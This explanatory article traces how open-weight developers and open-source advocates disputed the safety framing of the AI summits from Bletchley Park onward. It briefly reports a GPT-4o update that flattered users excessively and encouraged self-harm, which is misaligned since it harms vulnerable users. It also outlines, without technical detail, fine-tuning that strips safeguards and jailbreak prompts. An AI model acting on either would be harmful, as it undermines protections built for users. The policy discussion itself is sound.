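# Open-weight developers and open-source advocates against the safety framing of the AI summits

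## What are open-weight models, and what were the AI summits?

The AI summits are a series of international meetings where governments discuss artificial intelligence and its risks with technology companies and researchers. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The early summits concentrated on severe dangers from the most capable systems, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks and a loss of human control over the systems. Companies that publish their AI models for anyone to download and campaigners for open-source software objected to this safety framing, mainly to the idea that publishing a model is itself a danger.

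### Weights, and who holds them

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists mostly of numbers called weights. There are billions of them, according to Shivam in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*. Training adjusts the weights until the model can handle language, code or images, and the finished weights determine how it responds to a request. The program that runs them is short by comparison, so anyone with a copy of the weights and large enough computers can run the model.

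Most leading companies keep their models' weights private. Customers can use these closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through the developer's own application or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Closed models vary in how much access they allow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Google's Flamingo, which outsiders could not use at all, Midjourney's image generator, which people use through an interface the company controls, and GPT-5, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune without receiving the weights. Fine-tuning means training a model a little further on one's own examples.

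An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A recent example is Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the company opened a preview through its API on 6 October 2026 and released the weights for download on 29 October. In between, Large 4 was in practice a closed model, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Mistral continued to train it. People who download the model may not be able to run it at home, since by Mistral's own count it has a trillion weights, and the examples in its documentation run it on eight graphics processors.

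Open source, in the strict sense, asks for more. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation that maintains the Open Source Definition for software, published a separate definition for AI in 2024. A system qualifies if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The developer must also supply what people need in order to do this:

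- the weights;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The definition does not require developers to release the training data, some of which they may have no right to share. The Initiative argues in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that training data differ from the source code of ordinary software because they help people study a model, but practitioners do not necessarily use them to modify one.

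Few large language models are fully open source. Apertus, which a Swiss consortium published in September 2025 with its data and code, is one. BLOOM, from the research project BigScience, comes close. Its weights, data and code are all available, but its licence restricts what users may do with them. Most models that people call open source are actually open-weight.

### Two consequences of publishing weights

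Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them. A company that finds a fault in a closed model can fix it for every user at once, or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published in August 2025. When the paper was written, users were downloading that model more than three million times a month from a single website.

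Websites that host models can delete their copies. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual users, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere or may already have one. Similarly, a developer can publish a corrected version of a model but cannot make anyone install it.

Anyone who has the weights can also alter the model, including its safeguards. The developer of a closed model usually trains it to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, monitors how it is used, and can block people who misuse it. The filters and monitoring are separate from the weights, so someone running a downloaded copy can leave the filters off, and the developer cannot see what that person does.

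The refusals are different because training builds them into the weights. Removing them takes some work, typically fine-tuning on examples in which the model complies. Casper and colleagues report that people have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models. They also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can only make this harder. Cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks") can defeat the safeguards of closed models as well as open ones, and researchers have bypassed some closed models' safeguards through the fine-tuning services that developers sell.

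The same two properties are much of the reason people value open weights. A user can keep running a model after its developer has withdrawn it or changed the price, and can keep confidential data on their own machines. A small company or a university can adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model. The release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, in January 2025 also let independent groups do safety research on a system close to the most advanced of its day.

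Specialists on both sides of the argument about openness accept these technical facts. The paper by Casper and colleagues has one co-author at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and two at the Center for AI Safety, which is known for warning of catastrophe. People disagree about how much harm follows from the facts and what anyone should do to prevent it.

### The summits

Four summits have taken place, and Switzerland is due to host the next in Geneva in 2027. The first focused on "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the time.

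| Summit | Date and place | Host | Official theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | 1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | Safety risks of frontier AI |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024, Seoul | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Safe, innovative and inclusive AI |
| AI Action Summit | 10–11 February 2025, Paris | France, with India as co-chair | Putting AI into practice, with an emphasis on inclusive and sustainable AI |
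| AI Impact Summit | 16–20 February 2026, New Delhi (extended by a day) | India | People, Planet and Progress |

The summits grew as their titles changed. Representatives of 29 governments and a few company executives attended the one at Bletchley Park, while the Paris summit had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Open models also received more attention at some summits than at others.

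Governments at these summits can sign declarations of shared aims, but the meetings cannot make law and no court enforces the declarations. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a text with the European Union. Signing is optional, and in Paris the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the final statement, which 58 countries signed.

Companies can also make their own promises at the summits. At Seoul, 16 companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments"). Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document describing how the company will assess severe risks and what it will do when they grow too large.

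Some of the summits' results outlasted the meetings. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, on the second day at Bletchley Park. At Paris, France announced a $400 million endowment for Current AI, a foundation that supports public datasets and open-source tools. The governments at Bletchley Park also requested the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The report draws on an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and it makes no specific policy recommendations. Reviewers of the 2026 edition, who did not necessarily endorse it, included Meta, Hugging Face and the Mozilla Foundation as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

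### The companies and campaigners in late 2023

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was the largest company supporting open weights when the first summit met. It had released Llama 2, a family of language models with downloadable weights, in July 2023, though some of its later models were closed. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded earlier in 2023, had just published its first open-weight model.

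Hugging Face was, and still is, more a host of models than a developer. Others post their weights on its website and users go there to find them, so the company has a stake in open release no matter who trains the models.

The campaigners came from older traditions of open software and open research. Mozilla is the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser. EleutherAI is a research group that was started by volunteers and publishes its models with training data and code. OpenUK represents Britain's open-technology industry. None of the three had a model business on Meta's scale to protect, and they sometimes disagreed with Meta, as in the earlier quarrel over Llama's licence.

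OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory) offered their leading models only through services that they or their parent companies controlled. OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. The division between the camps has since become less clear, because OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025 and Google now publishes those of its Gemma models. The summits included both camps. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both attended the one at Bletchley Park.

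### Why "open source" is a contested label

Meta presented Llama 2 as open source, but the licence had an unusual clause requiring any company with 700 million or more monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence (Fortune, 2023). The clause would have applied to Snapchat, which had reached 750 million. Meta also attached an Acceptable Use Policy that prohibited certain uses for everyone.

The Open Source Initiative rejected the label on both counts in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*. The user threshold breaks the Open Source Definition's rule against discriminating against persons or groups, and the use policy breaks its rule against limiting the fields in which people may use the software. The Initiative welcomed the release and did not question Meta's wish to hold off competitors, but it complained that Meta had confused open source with "resources available to some users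 under some conditions".

The rule about fields of use rests on the claim that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. The Initiative's example is the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, which ended up in medical devices and aeroplanes. On this view, even a clause requiring users to obey the law causes trouble, because laws conflict between countries and some are unjust. A restriction written for safety therefore disqualifies a licence, just as one written for commercial advantage does.

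Other advocates of openness differed more in tone than in substance. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* reproduces a post in which EleutherAI praised Meta for its most permissive licence yet but also accused it of spreading misinformation about what that licence was. Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source* quotes a warmer response from Amanda Brock, the chief executive of OpenUK. She conceded that the Initiative had not approved the licence but called Llama 2 "a significant release of Open Technology" that would help to move AI into more hands.

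Meta published Llama's weights and the code that runs the model, but not the code that trained it. Bengio and colleagues give this as another reason, besides the licence, that Llama does not typically count as open source. The Initiative's 2024 definition for AI made releasing the training code a formal requirement. Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, welcomed the definition's requirement on training data in ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024), and said it goes further than many supposedly open-source models do.

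Meta kept calling its models open source. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, written about a year after the first complaint, found that the licences for the Llama 3 series had kept the old restrictions and added new ones, including an exclusion of people in the European Union. That description of the exclusion may be too broad, because a commenter on the Initiative's forum quoted a clause from the Llama 4 licence that covers only multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

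Llama is the best-known case, and Mistral's Large 4 is another. Mistral describes the model as open-weight, but its licence requires a separate commercial agreement from anyone who wants to offer it to others as a service. Shivam points out that companies that campaign for open models often use "open source" and "open-weight" interchangeably, so a speaker who defends "open source" may well be defending only downloadable weights. The choice of term can also have legal consequences. European Union law relaxes some duties for developers who publish general-purpose models under a free licence, though news.at notes that this exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category that the law presumes to include those trained with very large amounts of computing power.

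## What did the Bletchley summit say about open models?

The British government hosted the Bletchley Park summit and published its papers. Officials used "open source", "open release" and "open access" to mean models whose weights anyone can download. They treated publishing the weights of a very capable model as a risk, mainly because nobody can undo it, but they also listed benefits. None of the papers proposed a ban, and the participants who discussed the question did not agree.

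### The papers published before the summit

On 25 October 2023, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for delegates to read before the summit. Eight outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, commented on it, but it did not represent their views or government policy.

The paper noted that an API leaves the developer in control, while open release is permanent and lets others cheaply remove a model's safety features or make it more capable. Anyone misusing a private copy would probably go unnoticed. The paper nevertheless called open release "essential for innovation" and for wider research, including on safety.

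They did not assume that an API was safe, either. They thought APIs might make misuse easier in one respect, because an API takes less skill and equipment to use than an open model. Other developers had also used responses from GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model, to train an open one called Alpaca, which lacked the original's safety features.

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) drew on the advice of more than 50 experts. It said that open models gave malicious people more opportunities and regulators more developers to deal with, but also let more people look for faults. There might be less misuse in a market with only a few closed models, but a safety failure or hidden bias in one of them could spread to everything built on it. The paper also warned that the companies behind those models might gain too much influence over their own regulation.

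Annex A reported that most of the experts consulted did not expect open models to catch up with the leading laboratories, because training costs were too high. It noted that Meta was an exception, since it had the money to compete and kept releasing larger models.

The other was a set of five scenarios for 2030, which the authors said were not predictions. In the first, open-source developers of the late 2020s combine several AI systems into agents that can plan and act on their own, and release them with few safeguards. Attacks on infrastructure become more frequent, and by 2030 intelligence services notice terrorist groups trying to make biological weapons with the new tools. Academics also use the tools to make rapid discoveries. In the second scenario, large technology companies tightly control access, and the main harms are unemployment and poverty. The authors deliberately left out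 mostly benign scenarios, so the first one's grim tone doesn't show that they thought open models were especially likely to end badly.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, was the most practical of the papers. It offered nine kinds of safety practice to the few companies working at the frontier, and officials stressed that they were not mandating any of them. Under the first, responsible capability scaling, a company would assess each model's risks, decide in advance how much risk was too much, and prepare to pause if a model exceeded that limit without the agreed protections.

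Officials discussed open release as part of this practice. They listed stages of deployment, from use inside the company, through public release by API, to "irreversible deployment, for example, open-sourcing of models". They advised companies to deploy a model in small or reversible ways first, so that the companies could notice harm while they could still limit it. They also asked companies to accept that some models might remain riskier in open form even after efforts to make them safe, but added that the benefits of open models to researchers might in some cases outweigh the risks.

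Several of the other practices, such as securing weights against theft and banning people who misuse a model, only work if the developer keeps the weights private. Officials acknowledged this in their advice on misuse, which they limited to models offered through APIs. They noted that a developer of open models could still try to enforce its licence, and that outside evaluators have more opportunities to test open models. A company could therefore have followed the guidance and still published the weights of a model it had found to be low-risk, though this would have been much harder for a high-risk model.

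### The roundtables

The two-day programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed open source as a topic for two of the eight roundtables on 1 November. One roundtable was about unexpected jumps in what AI can do, and the other was about what national policymakers should do. The topics listed for the second included monitoring, accountability, licensing and approaches to open-source models.

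As host, the UK government went over the main points of each discussion with its chair and published them the same day in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). It noted that the document was not British policy. These are short summaries of conversations, so the participants did not necessarily all support every statement in them.

The fullest passage on open models is in the summary of roundtable 2, on unexpected jumps in AI capability, which Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired. It lists some benefits of "open access models", such as transparency and help for research, but says that nobody can withdraw one with dangerous capabilities after its release. The potential for misuse therefore "merits particular concern", although the participants wanted an open discussion to balance risks and benefits. Earlier, the summary calls for developers to build and test all new frontier models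 rigorously and in secure conditions.

Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, chaired roundtable 7, on international cooperation. Open models appear there in half a sentence. The participants expected the number of countries hosting frontier systems to grow rapidly, "including open-source models which can quickly spread", and gave this as a reason for countries to work together. They did not say whether the spread was good or bad.

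Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, chaired Roundtable 8, on the role of scientists. The session's summary includes a request "to discuss open and closed release but not too heatedly" and a note that model size matters in that discussion. This presumably means that a small open model deserves less worry than a very large one, but the summary does not explain. The participants also wanted off switches that nobody could remove, which would be difficult to guarantee in a model that people can download and alter. But they warned against the concentration of power seen with the internet, a common argument for openness.

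The other summaries contain nothing specific on the subject, even the one from roundtable 6, whose brief included open-source policy. Participants in roundtable 1, on misuse, expected risks to grow as frontier systems became more accessible to "bad actors", but the summary does not specifically mention published weights. Participants in roundtable 5, on what developers should do, thought society might need to become more resilient because capable AI systems would be widespread, which comes close to accepting that controls on release would not be enough.

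Open models came up on the second day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) for 2 November covers three further roundtables without mentioning open models, but its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) includes "a debate about open-source models" in a list of eight subjects for future meetings. According to that entry, open models might pose particular safety risks but might also promote innovation and transparency. Another entry covers a suggestion by some participants that models in general, open or closed, should have to pass through certain "gates" before deployment.

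*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) was the only text about AI safety as a whole that the governments themselves agreed on. It begins with a general commitment to safe, trustworthy and human-centred AI. It apparently takes no position on open models, since the UK government's account of what countries agreed covers a shared understanding of frontier risks, joint research and the special responsibility of frontier developers, but not how developers release their models.

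### The argument from irreversible release

The British papers contain the parts of an argument for caution, although nobody wrote it out in one place. It runs roughly as follows:

1. General-purpose models will become more capable.
2. Some future models will be able to help many people do severe harm, for example by designing a biological weapon or attacking computer networks.
3. A developer cannot take back weights it has published.
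4. People who hold the weights can remove the safeguards.
5. So a developer should test a model for dangerous capabilities before publishing its weights, and should not publish them if the danger is too great.

The third and fourth premises described how open models already worked in 2023, and people on both sides accepted them. The first and second were forecasts, and the first was the safer one. Annex A described it as almost certain that frontier models would improve over the next few years, as long as developers kept their access to money, data, skills and computing power.

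In its discussion paper, the UK government reported that experts disagreed about how much AI would add to biological risks. It was unclear whether frontier models gave people anything that existing tools such as web search did not, because studies had not yet controlled for this. A week later, the summary of roundtable 1 stated more confidently that the best models of the day already made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks and design biological or chemical weapons.

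The argument can still have force if the second premise is only fairly likely. A company that keeps a harmless model private can publish it a year later, having lost a year of benefits, but it has no similar way to correct the mistake of publishing a dangerous one. When a company is unsure which kind of model it has, this difference is a reason to keep the model private at first.

Open models can also become more dangerous after release. The discussion paper pointed out that users often discover abilities that pre-release tests missed. Better prompts, added tools and further fine-tuning can improve a model at a tiny fraction of the original training cost, and anyone with access to the trained model can attempt this. A model might therefore pass every test at release and cross a dangerous threshold two years later. The developer of a closed model could then test it again and restrict access.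 I think this is the hardest part of the argument for defenders of open release to answer, because it applies even to developers that test carefully.

The government described safety testing in 2023 as ad hoc, without established standards. If tests before release cannot be trusted, advice to test first comes close to advice not to publish, which none of the British papers recommended. The argument for testing first also leaves out the benefits that waiting would delay. A month before the summit, Seger (2023), at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had written that open release allows outside oversight, speeds up progress and spreads control over AI more widely. The government thanked the Centre for contributing to *Emerging processes*, but the acknowledgement does not show which passages the Centre influenced.

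### Did Bletchley frame open source as a risk?

The papers offer some support for the view that Bletchley treated open source as a danger. Officials put open-sourcing at the irreversible end of their list of deployment stages. The organisers assigned it to a roundtable on risks from unexpected advances, and the longest passage on open-sourcing in the summaries is a warning.

Politico's report of 3 November, in a copy from OpenUK (2023), counted seven mentions of open models in the government's summary. That total is correct for the first-day summaries, but it could overstate the attention open models received, because two mentions are in descriptions of what sessions would cover and three are in a single bullet point from roundtable 2. However, participants told Politico that they had discussed open source heavily, so the summaries may understate how much it came up.

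The papers also mention benefits in nearly every passage about risks. The summit's main subject was frontier AI rather than open models, and the examples officials gave when defining it were the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, all of them closed. Officials worried mostly about what would happen if models at least that powerful became available to download.

Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, went further in defence of openness. He told Politico on 2 November that he could see tiny start-ups becoming billion-dollar companies within months by building on open source, and that there was "a very high bar to restrict open source in any way". The summary of the roundtable he chaired that day does not mention the subject, but Politico found the other politicians it spoke to leaned the same way. By the time of the Seoul summit, Computing's *How the UK can stay one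 move ahead in AI policy chess* credited the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, with firm support for open source.

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who attended some of the roundtables, described the disagreement more sharply than the official summaries did. She told Politico that there was "no real consensus". She thought the case for open source was a bit like saying that anyone can have a gun, but that a ban would give all the power to the big companies.

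On this evidence, the British government presented the open release of highly capable models as a particular risk, but it did not present open source in general as a threat. Its deputy prime minister publicly opposed restricting open source.

### Who attended

Matt Clifford, one of the summit's main organisers, said it would be limited to about 100 attendees because the venue was small and he wanted a focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The government later put the number of representatives at about 150.

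The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes supporters of open models such as Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, Stability AI, EleutherAI and the Mozilla Foundation. They were a minority on a list of 40 companies and industry bodies and 46 universities, charities and research organisations. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the companies and industry bodies were American. The research organisations included the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, both of which campaign on catastrophic risk.

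Some openness advocates had more access than others. Meta was one of seven companies that published safety policies before the summit, and officials had shown those companies *Emerging processes* in advance. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the second day, listed Meta and Mistral among ten companies but did not include Hugging Face, Stability AI or EleutherAI.

The summit's guest list did not include OpenUK, the Open Source Initiative or GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers share code. Amanda Brock of OpenUK and Peter Cihon of GitHub spoke instead at the AI Fringe, a series of events held the same week. Politico did not report either of them complaining about being left out. Brock did complain that many people had opinions about open source but very few understood it. She said people at recent party conferences had told her that open source needed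 regulating but could not say what it was.

Other critics objected to the choice of subject. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) pointed to a speech in London that week in which the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, urged governments to look at near-term risks from AI. Politico had noted that civil-society groups shared her concerns. Inside the summit, participants in roundtable 4, on AI's effects on society, asked governments to give ordinary citizens a say in how they use AI, and those in roundtable 8 wanted to include the public and more countries and languages.

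## What did open-weight developers and open-source advocates object to?

Most people who published open models or campaigned for them accepted that such models carry some risk. They objected to the remedy they expected governments to choose, which was to leave the most capable models with a few companies that keep their weights private. They argued that outside scrutiny makes AI safer, that closed control concentrates power, that talk of extreme risks was speculative and drew attention away from present harms, and that rules should cover what people do with a model rather than research or release.

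### Meta's case before the summit

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times on 19 October 2023 that regulating AI research and development was "incredibly counterproductive", and compared it to regulating aviation before modern aircraft existed, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. He blamed a "superiority complex" among leading companies that trusted only themselves to develop AI safely. LeCun had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but by 2023 he was publicly disagreeing with both of them about how dangerous AI was.

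His reasons were partly technical. In the same interview, he said that the models of the day did not understand the world and could not plan or truly reason, and that human-like AI would need several "conceptual breakthroughs". He called the idea that they could annihilate humanity "preposterous". He also thought that science fiction had taught people to confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. But *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, in The Decoder, reported that he had "no question" that machines would one day surpass human intelligence in most areas. He disagreed with Hinton and Bengio mainly about how soon this would happen and whether people could control such machines.

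On 29 October LeCun continued the argument in a post on X, which DailyAI reproduces. He told Hinton, Bengio and like-minded researchers that their warnings gave "ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open research. If the researchers' campaigns succeeded, he wrote, a small number of companies would control AI, which would be a different kind of catastrophe.

In the same exchange LeCun accused three heads of closed laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, of attempting "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, was more guarded. He said he could not read Altman's mind, but that many large companies "would find it convenient" not to compete with open models (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime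 Minister compares AI fears*). Hassabis denied the charge to CNBC on 31 October, in an interview that NBC Chicago republished as *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. The evidence for the charge was circumstantial. CNBC reported that DeepMind was closely informing the British government's approach. IRIS, a French think tank, noted in its commentary *Bletchley Park AI Summit* (2023) that Altman had asked the US Congress for regulation and then threatened to leave Europe over broader rules. These facts show access and self-interest, but not that anyone sought a rule in order to shut out open models. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 17 experts about industry influence in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. The experts worried mainly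 that companies would obtain weak rules or none, which is nearly the opposite of what LeCun alleged.

At an event in London just before the summit, Meta's Nick Clegg described a "Dutch auction" in which critics tried to outdo one another with outlandish theories. He compared fears about AI to an earlier "moral panic" about video games, and said radio, the bicycle and the internet had caused similar alarm. He also recalled predictions that driverless vehicles would leave truck drivers without work within ten years, whereas the United States now had a shortage of them. Hogg adds that in July Clegg had called large language models "quite stupid". Clegg's historical examples are a fair reason not to trust confident forecasts, but they are weak evidence about whether a future model could help someone make a weapon, since none of them involved that kind of danger.

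LeCun joined Clegg at Bletchley Park. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day. He wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that Meta had turned up "in force" to present an optimistic view of AI.

### Mistral, Hugging Face, OpenUK and GitHub

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued mainly that the duty to distribute AI safely "lies with the application maker". The company's first model, Mistral 7B, had no built-in moderation, and users found that it would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which Meta's Llama, ChatGPT and Google's Bard refused to do. "It was not a mistake," Mensch said at the Sifted Summit, a technology conference, on 4 October 2023. He thought the safest method was to build a model that could answer anything and then instruct it about what to refuse.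 He also thought companies like Mistral should supply tools for adding safeguards. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) also reports that he compared the model to a programming language, which people can use to write malware.

Mensch returned to the comparison after the summit, when the European Union was considering rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build applications on. Willison (2023) quotes him on 16 November: "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." Mensch said that governments ban malware and strengthen networks but do not regulate the programming language C.

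Hugging Face put more weight on responsible practice. At a workshop that Stanford researchers organised that autumn, Yacine Jernite, who led the company's work on machine learning and society, described measures such as tracking models' carbon emissions, adopting ethical charters and using Responsible AI Licenses, which forbid certain uses. According to Stanford CRFM's *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* (2023), another panellist warned that "It is not costless to release highly-capable systems out into the public". Hugging Face's use of such measures suggests that it partly agreed, since ethical charters would be unnecessary if releasing a model had no downsides.

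Amanda Brock of OpenUK and Peter Cihon of GitHub spoke at the AI Fringe on 2 November. Brock said that open models were more transparent and reduced the risk of everyone depending on one company's model and suffering when it failed. Cihon mainly offered a way to assess possible misuse rather than a defence of openness. According to Politico's *Open Season* (2023), he said he always asked two questions: how bad a problem such as misinformation becomes once AI is involved, and what the marginal risk of making a model openly available is. Marginal risk means the extra risk beyond what people can already do with closed models and other tools.

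### The Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness

Mozilla published the most widely supported objection, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, on 31 October, the day before the summit. It had about 150 signatures in early press reports and more than 1,500 within about a week. It now has 1,821.

The signatories conceded that "openly available models come with risks and vulnerabilities," because malicious people may abuse the models and ill-equipped developers may deploy them. But they argued that proprietary technology has the same problems and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control is the only way to protect society from large-scale harm.

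The statement objected to the idea that closed control was the only path to safety, which none of the British papers had claimed. The signatories did not claim a right to publish every model, so someone could sign and still think that a developer should keep a particular dangerous model private. They also did not reject regulation as such, but warned against rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" without saying which kind that was.

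The signatories wrote that they held "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", and that people were still debating what "open" meant for AI. Acknowledging these disagreements allowed Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, which had rejected Meta's use of the term, to sign alongside LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta. But it also meant that the statement had no answer to the argument that release is irreversible, and no guidance for a developer that discovers a model it has already published is dangerous.

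Their requests were modest. They wanted investment in a range of approaches "from open source to open science", so that independent researchers could study harms and new companies could enter the field. They also wanted more oversight, and proposed helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems.

Several signatories became important in the later dispute:

| Signatory | Affiliation on the statement | Position |
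|---|---|---|
| Camille François | Columbia University | First name on the list |
| Arthur Mensch | Mistral | Chief executive |
| Cédric O | Mistral | Former French junior minister for digital affairs |
| Yann LeCun | Meta | Chief AI scientist |
| Anne Bouverot | École normale supérieure, a Paris university | Later the French president's envoy for the Paris summit |
| Jean-Noël Barrot | French government | Minister for digital affairs at the time |

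Barrot signed the best-known protest against the safety framing while serving as a minister of France, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration. The two positions were compatible, since the declaration apparently contained nothing against open models. France was already due to host a later summit, but the list of names does not show that the French signatories coordinated.

Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, and François explained the statement's purpose about a week later in *A Third Way on AI*. They described open source as neither "a silver bullet nor a danger". They objected to the summit's focus on self-regulation by companies, "which isn't really governance at all", and to hints that governments might license large language models. In their view, some people were using the fear of extinction to promote measures that would shut down open-source AI altogether.

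### Does outside scrutiny make models safer?

With ordinary software, anyone who can read the source code can look for flaws and offer repairs. The Joint Statement applied this reasoning to AI. It said that scrutiny had made technology safer "time and time again", but gave no examples. Surman and François gave one, that open-source work had caught critical bugs in the tools developers use to build AI. Those tools are ordinary software, so the example does not settle whether publishing a model's weights has the same effect.

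Yi Zeng, who chaired the Bletchley roundtable on unexpected advances, recalled how much his generation of computer scientists had gained from the free operating systems Linux and BSD, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. But he was unsure that the open-source approach could continue with very large models whose behaviour was so uncertain. "How can we ensure that it is not misused and abused?" he asked. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told The Verge earlier that year that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise".

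Model weights differ from software in at least two ways that weaken the comparison. Programmers can read source code to work out what it will do, but people mostly learn what a model does by testing it. Developers also cannot make anyone install a corrected version. So outsiders may well find more faults in an open model, but finding them helps less than it would with a web browser.

Developers can also let selected outsiders examine their models without publishing anything. On the second day at Bletchley Park, several large companies, including OpenAI and Meta, agreed to let governments test their models for safety risks before release. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* notes that the agreement was not binding. It also left the testing to people chosen by governments and companies, while the signatories wanted independent researchers to be able to investigate without permission.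 Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, has since made this point more strongly in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). He complains of a "permissioned frontier", where the best scientists can study the most advanced models only by joining one of a handful of secretive laboratories. He argues that if the risks are as grave as those laboratories believe, more researchers should be working on them.

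That is the strongest part of the case for scrutiny, since a company may not want to fund research that embarrasses it. But it supports giving many researchers deep access, and publishing the weights for everyone is only one way to do that. Publishing them can also reveal too little. Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call* asks companies to disclose their models' carbon footprint and the conditions of the workers who help train them, neither of which the weights reveal.

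### Does closed control concentrate power?

LeCun feared that if governments regulated open-source AI "out of existence", a few companies from the American West Coast and China would control AI platforms and therefore people's "entire digital diet". He considered this a threat to democracy and cultural diversity. The argument depends on people getting much of their information through AI assistants, which would let whoever controls the assistants influence what a whole country reads.

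Others made the same case on market and technological grounds. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist who later signed the Joint Statement, had welcomed open models in May 2023 because they took control away from companies like Google and OpenAI. In *Big Tech Isn't Prepared for A.I.'s Next Chapter* (Schneier on Security, 2023), he gave the example of the free software on which enthusiasts had built much of the modern web.

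*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by the research group fast.ai, argues that rules keeping models out of public hands would not stop the most powerful or least scrupulous groups, which could train their own models or obtain existing ones through bribery, blackmail or theft. The rules would deny models to everyone else, and the groups that had them might then become more powerful than any state. The essay warns that such large differences in power have led to violence and subjugation in the past.

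Opponents answered that spreading a dangerous capability is also a risk. Hassabis told CNBC that misuse by "bad actors" raised questions about the proliferation of AI systems and access to them. Wendy Hall had told Politico that she saw danger both in spreading the technology and in leaving it to big companies. In early 2024, a House of Lords committee noted that open models offered greater access and competition but raised concerns about uncontrollable proliferation, according to Computer Weekly.

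The risk of theft is not necessarily a reason to publish a model, because a government could instead require the developer to guard it better. Even a successful theft would initially give the weights to one group, not everyone. The essay's argument is stronger when applied to governments and large companies, since they could build a powerful model without stealing one, and better security would not protect the public from them.

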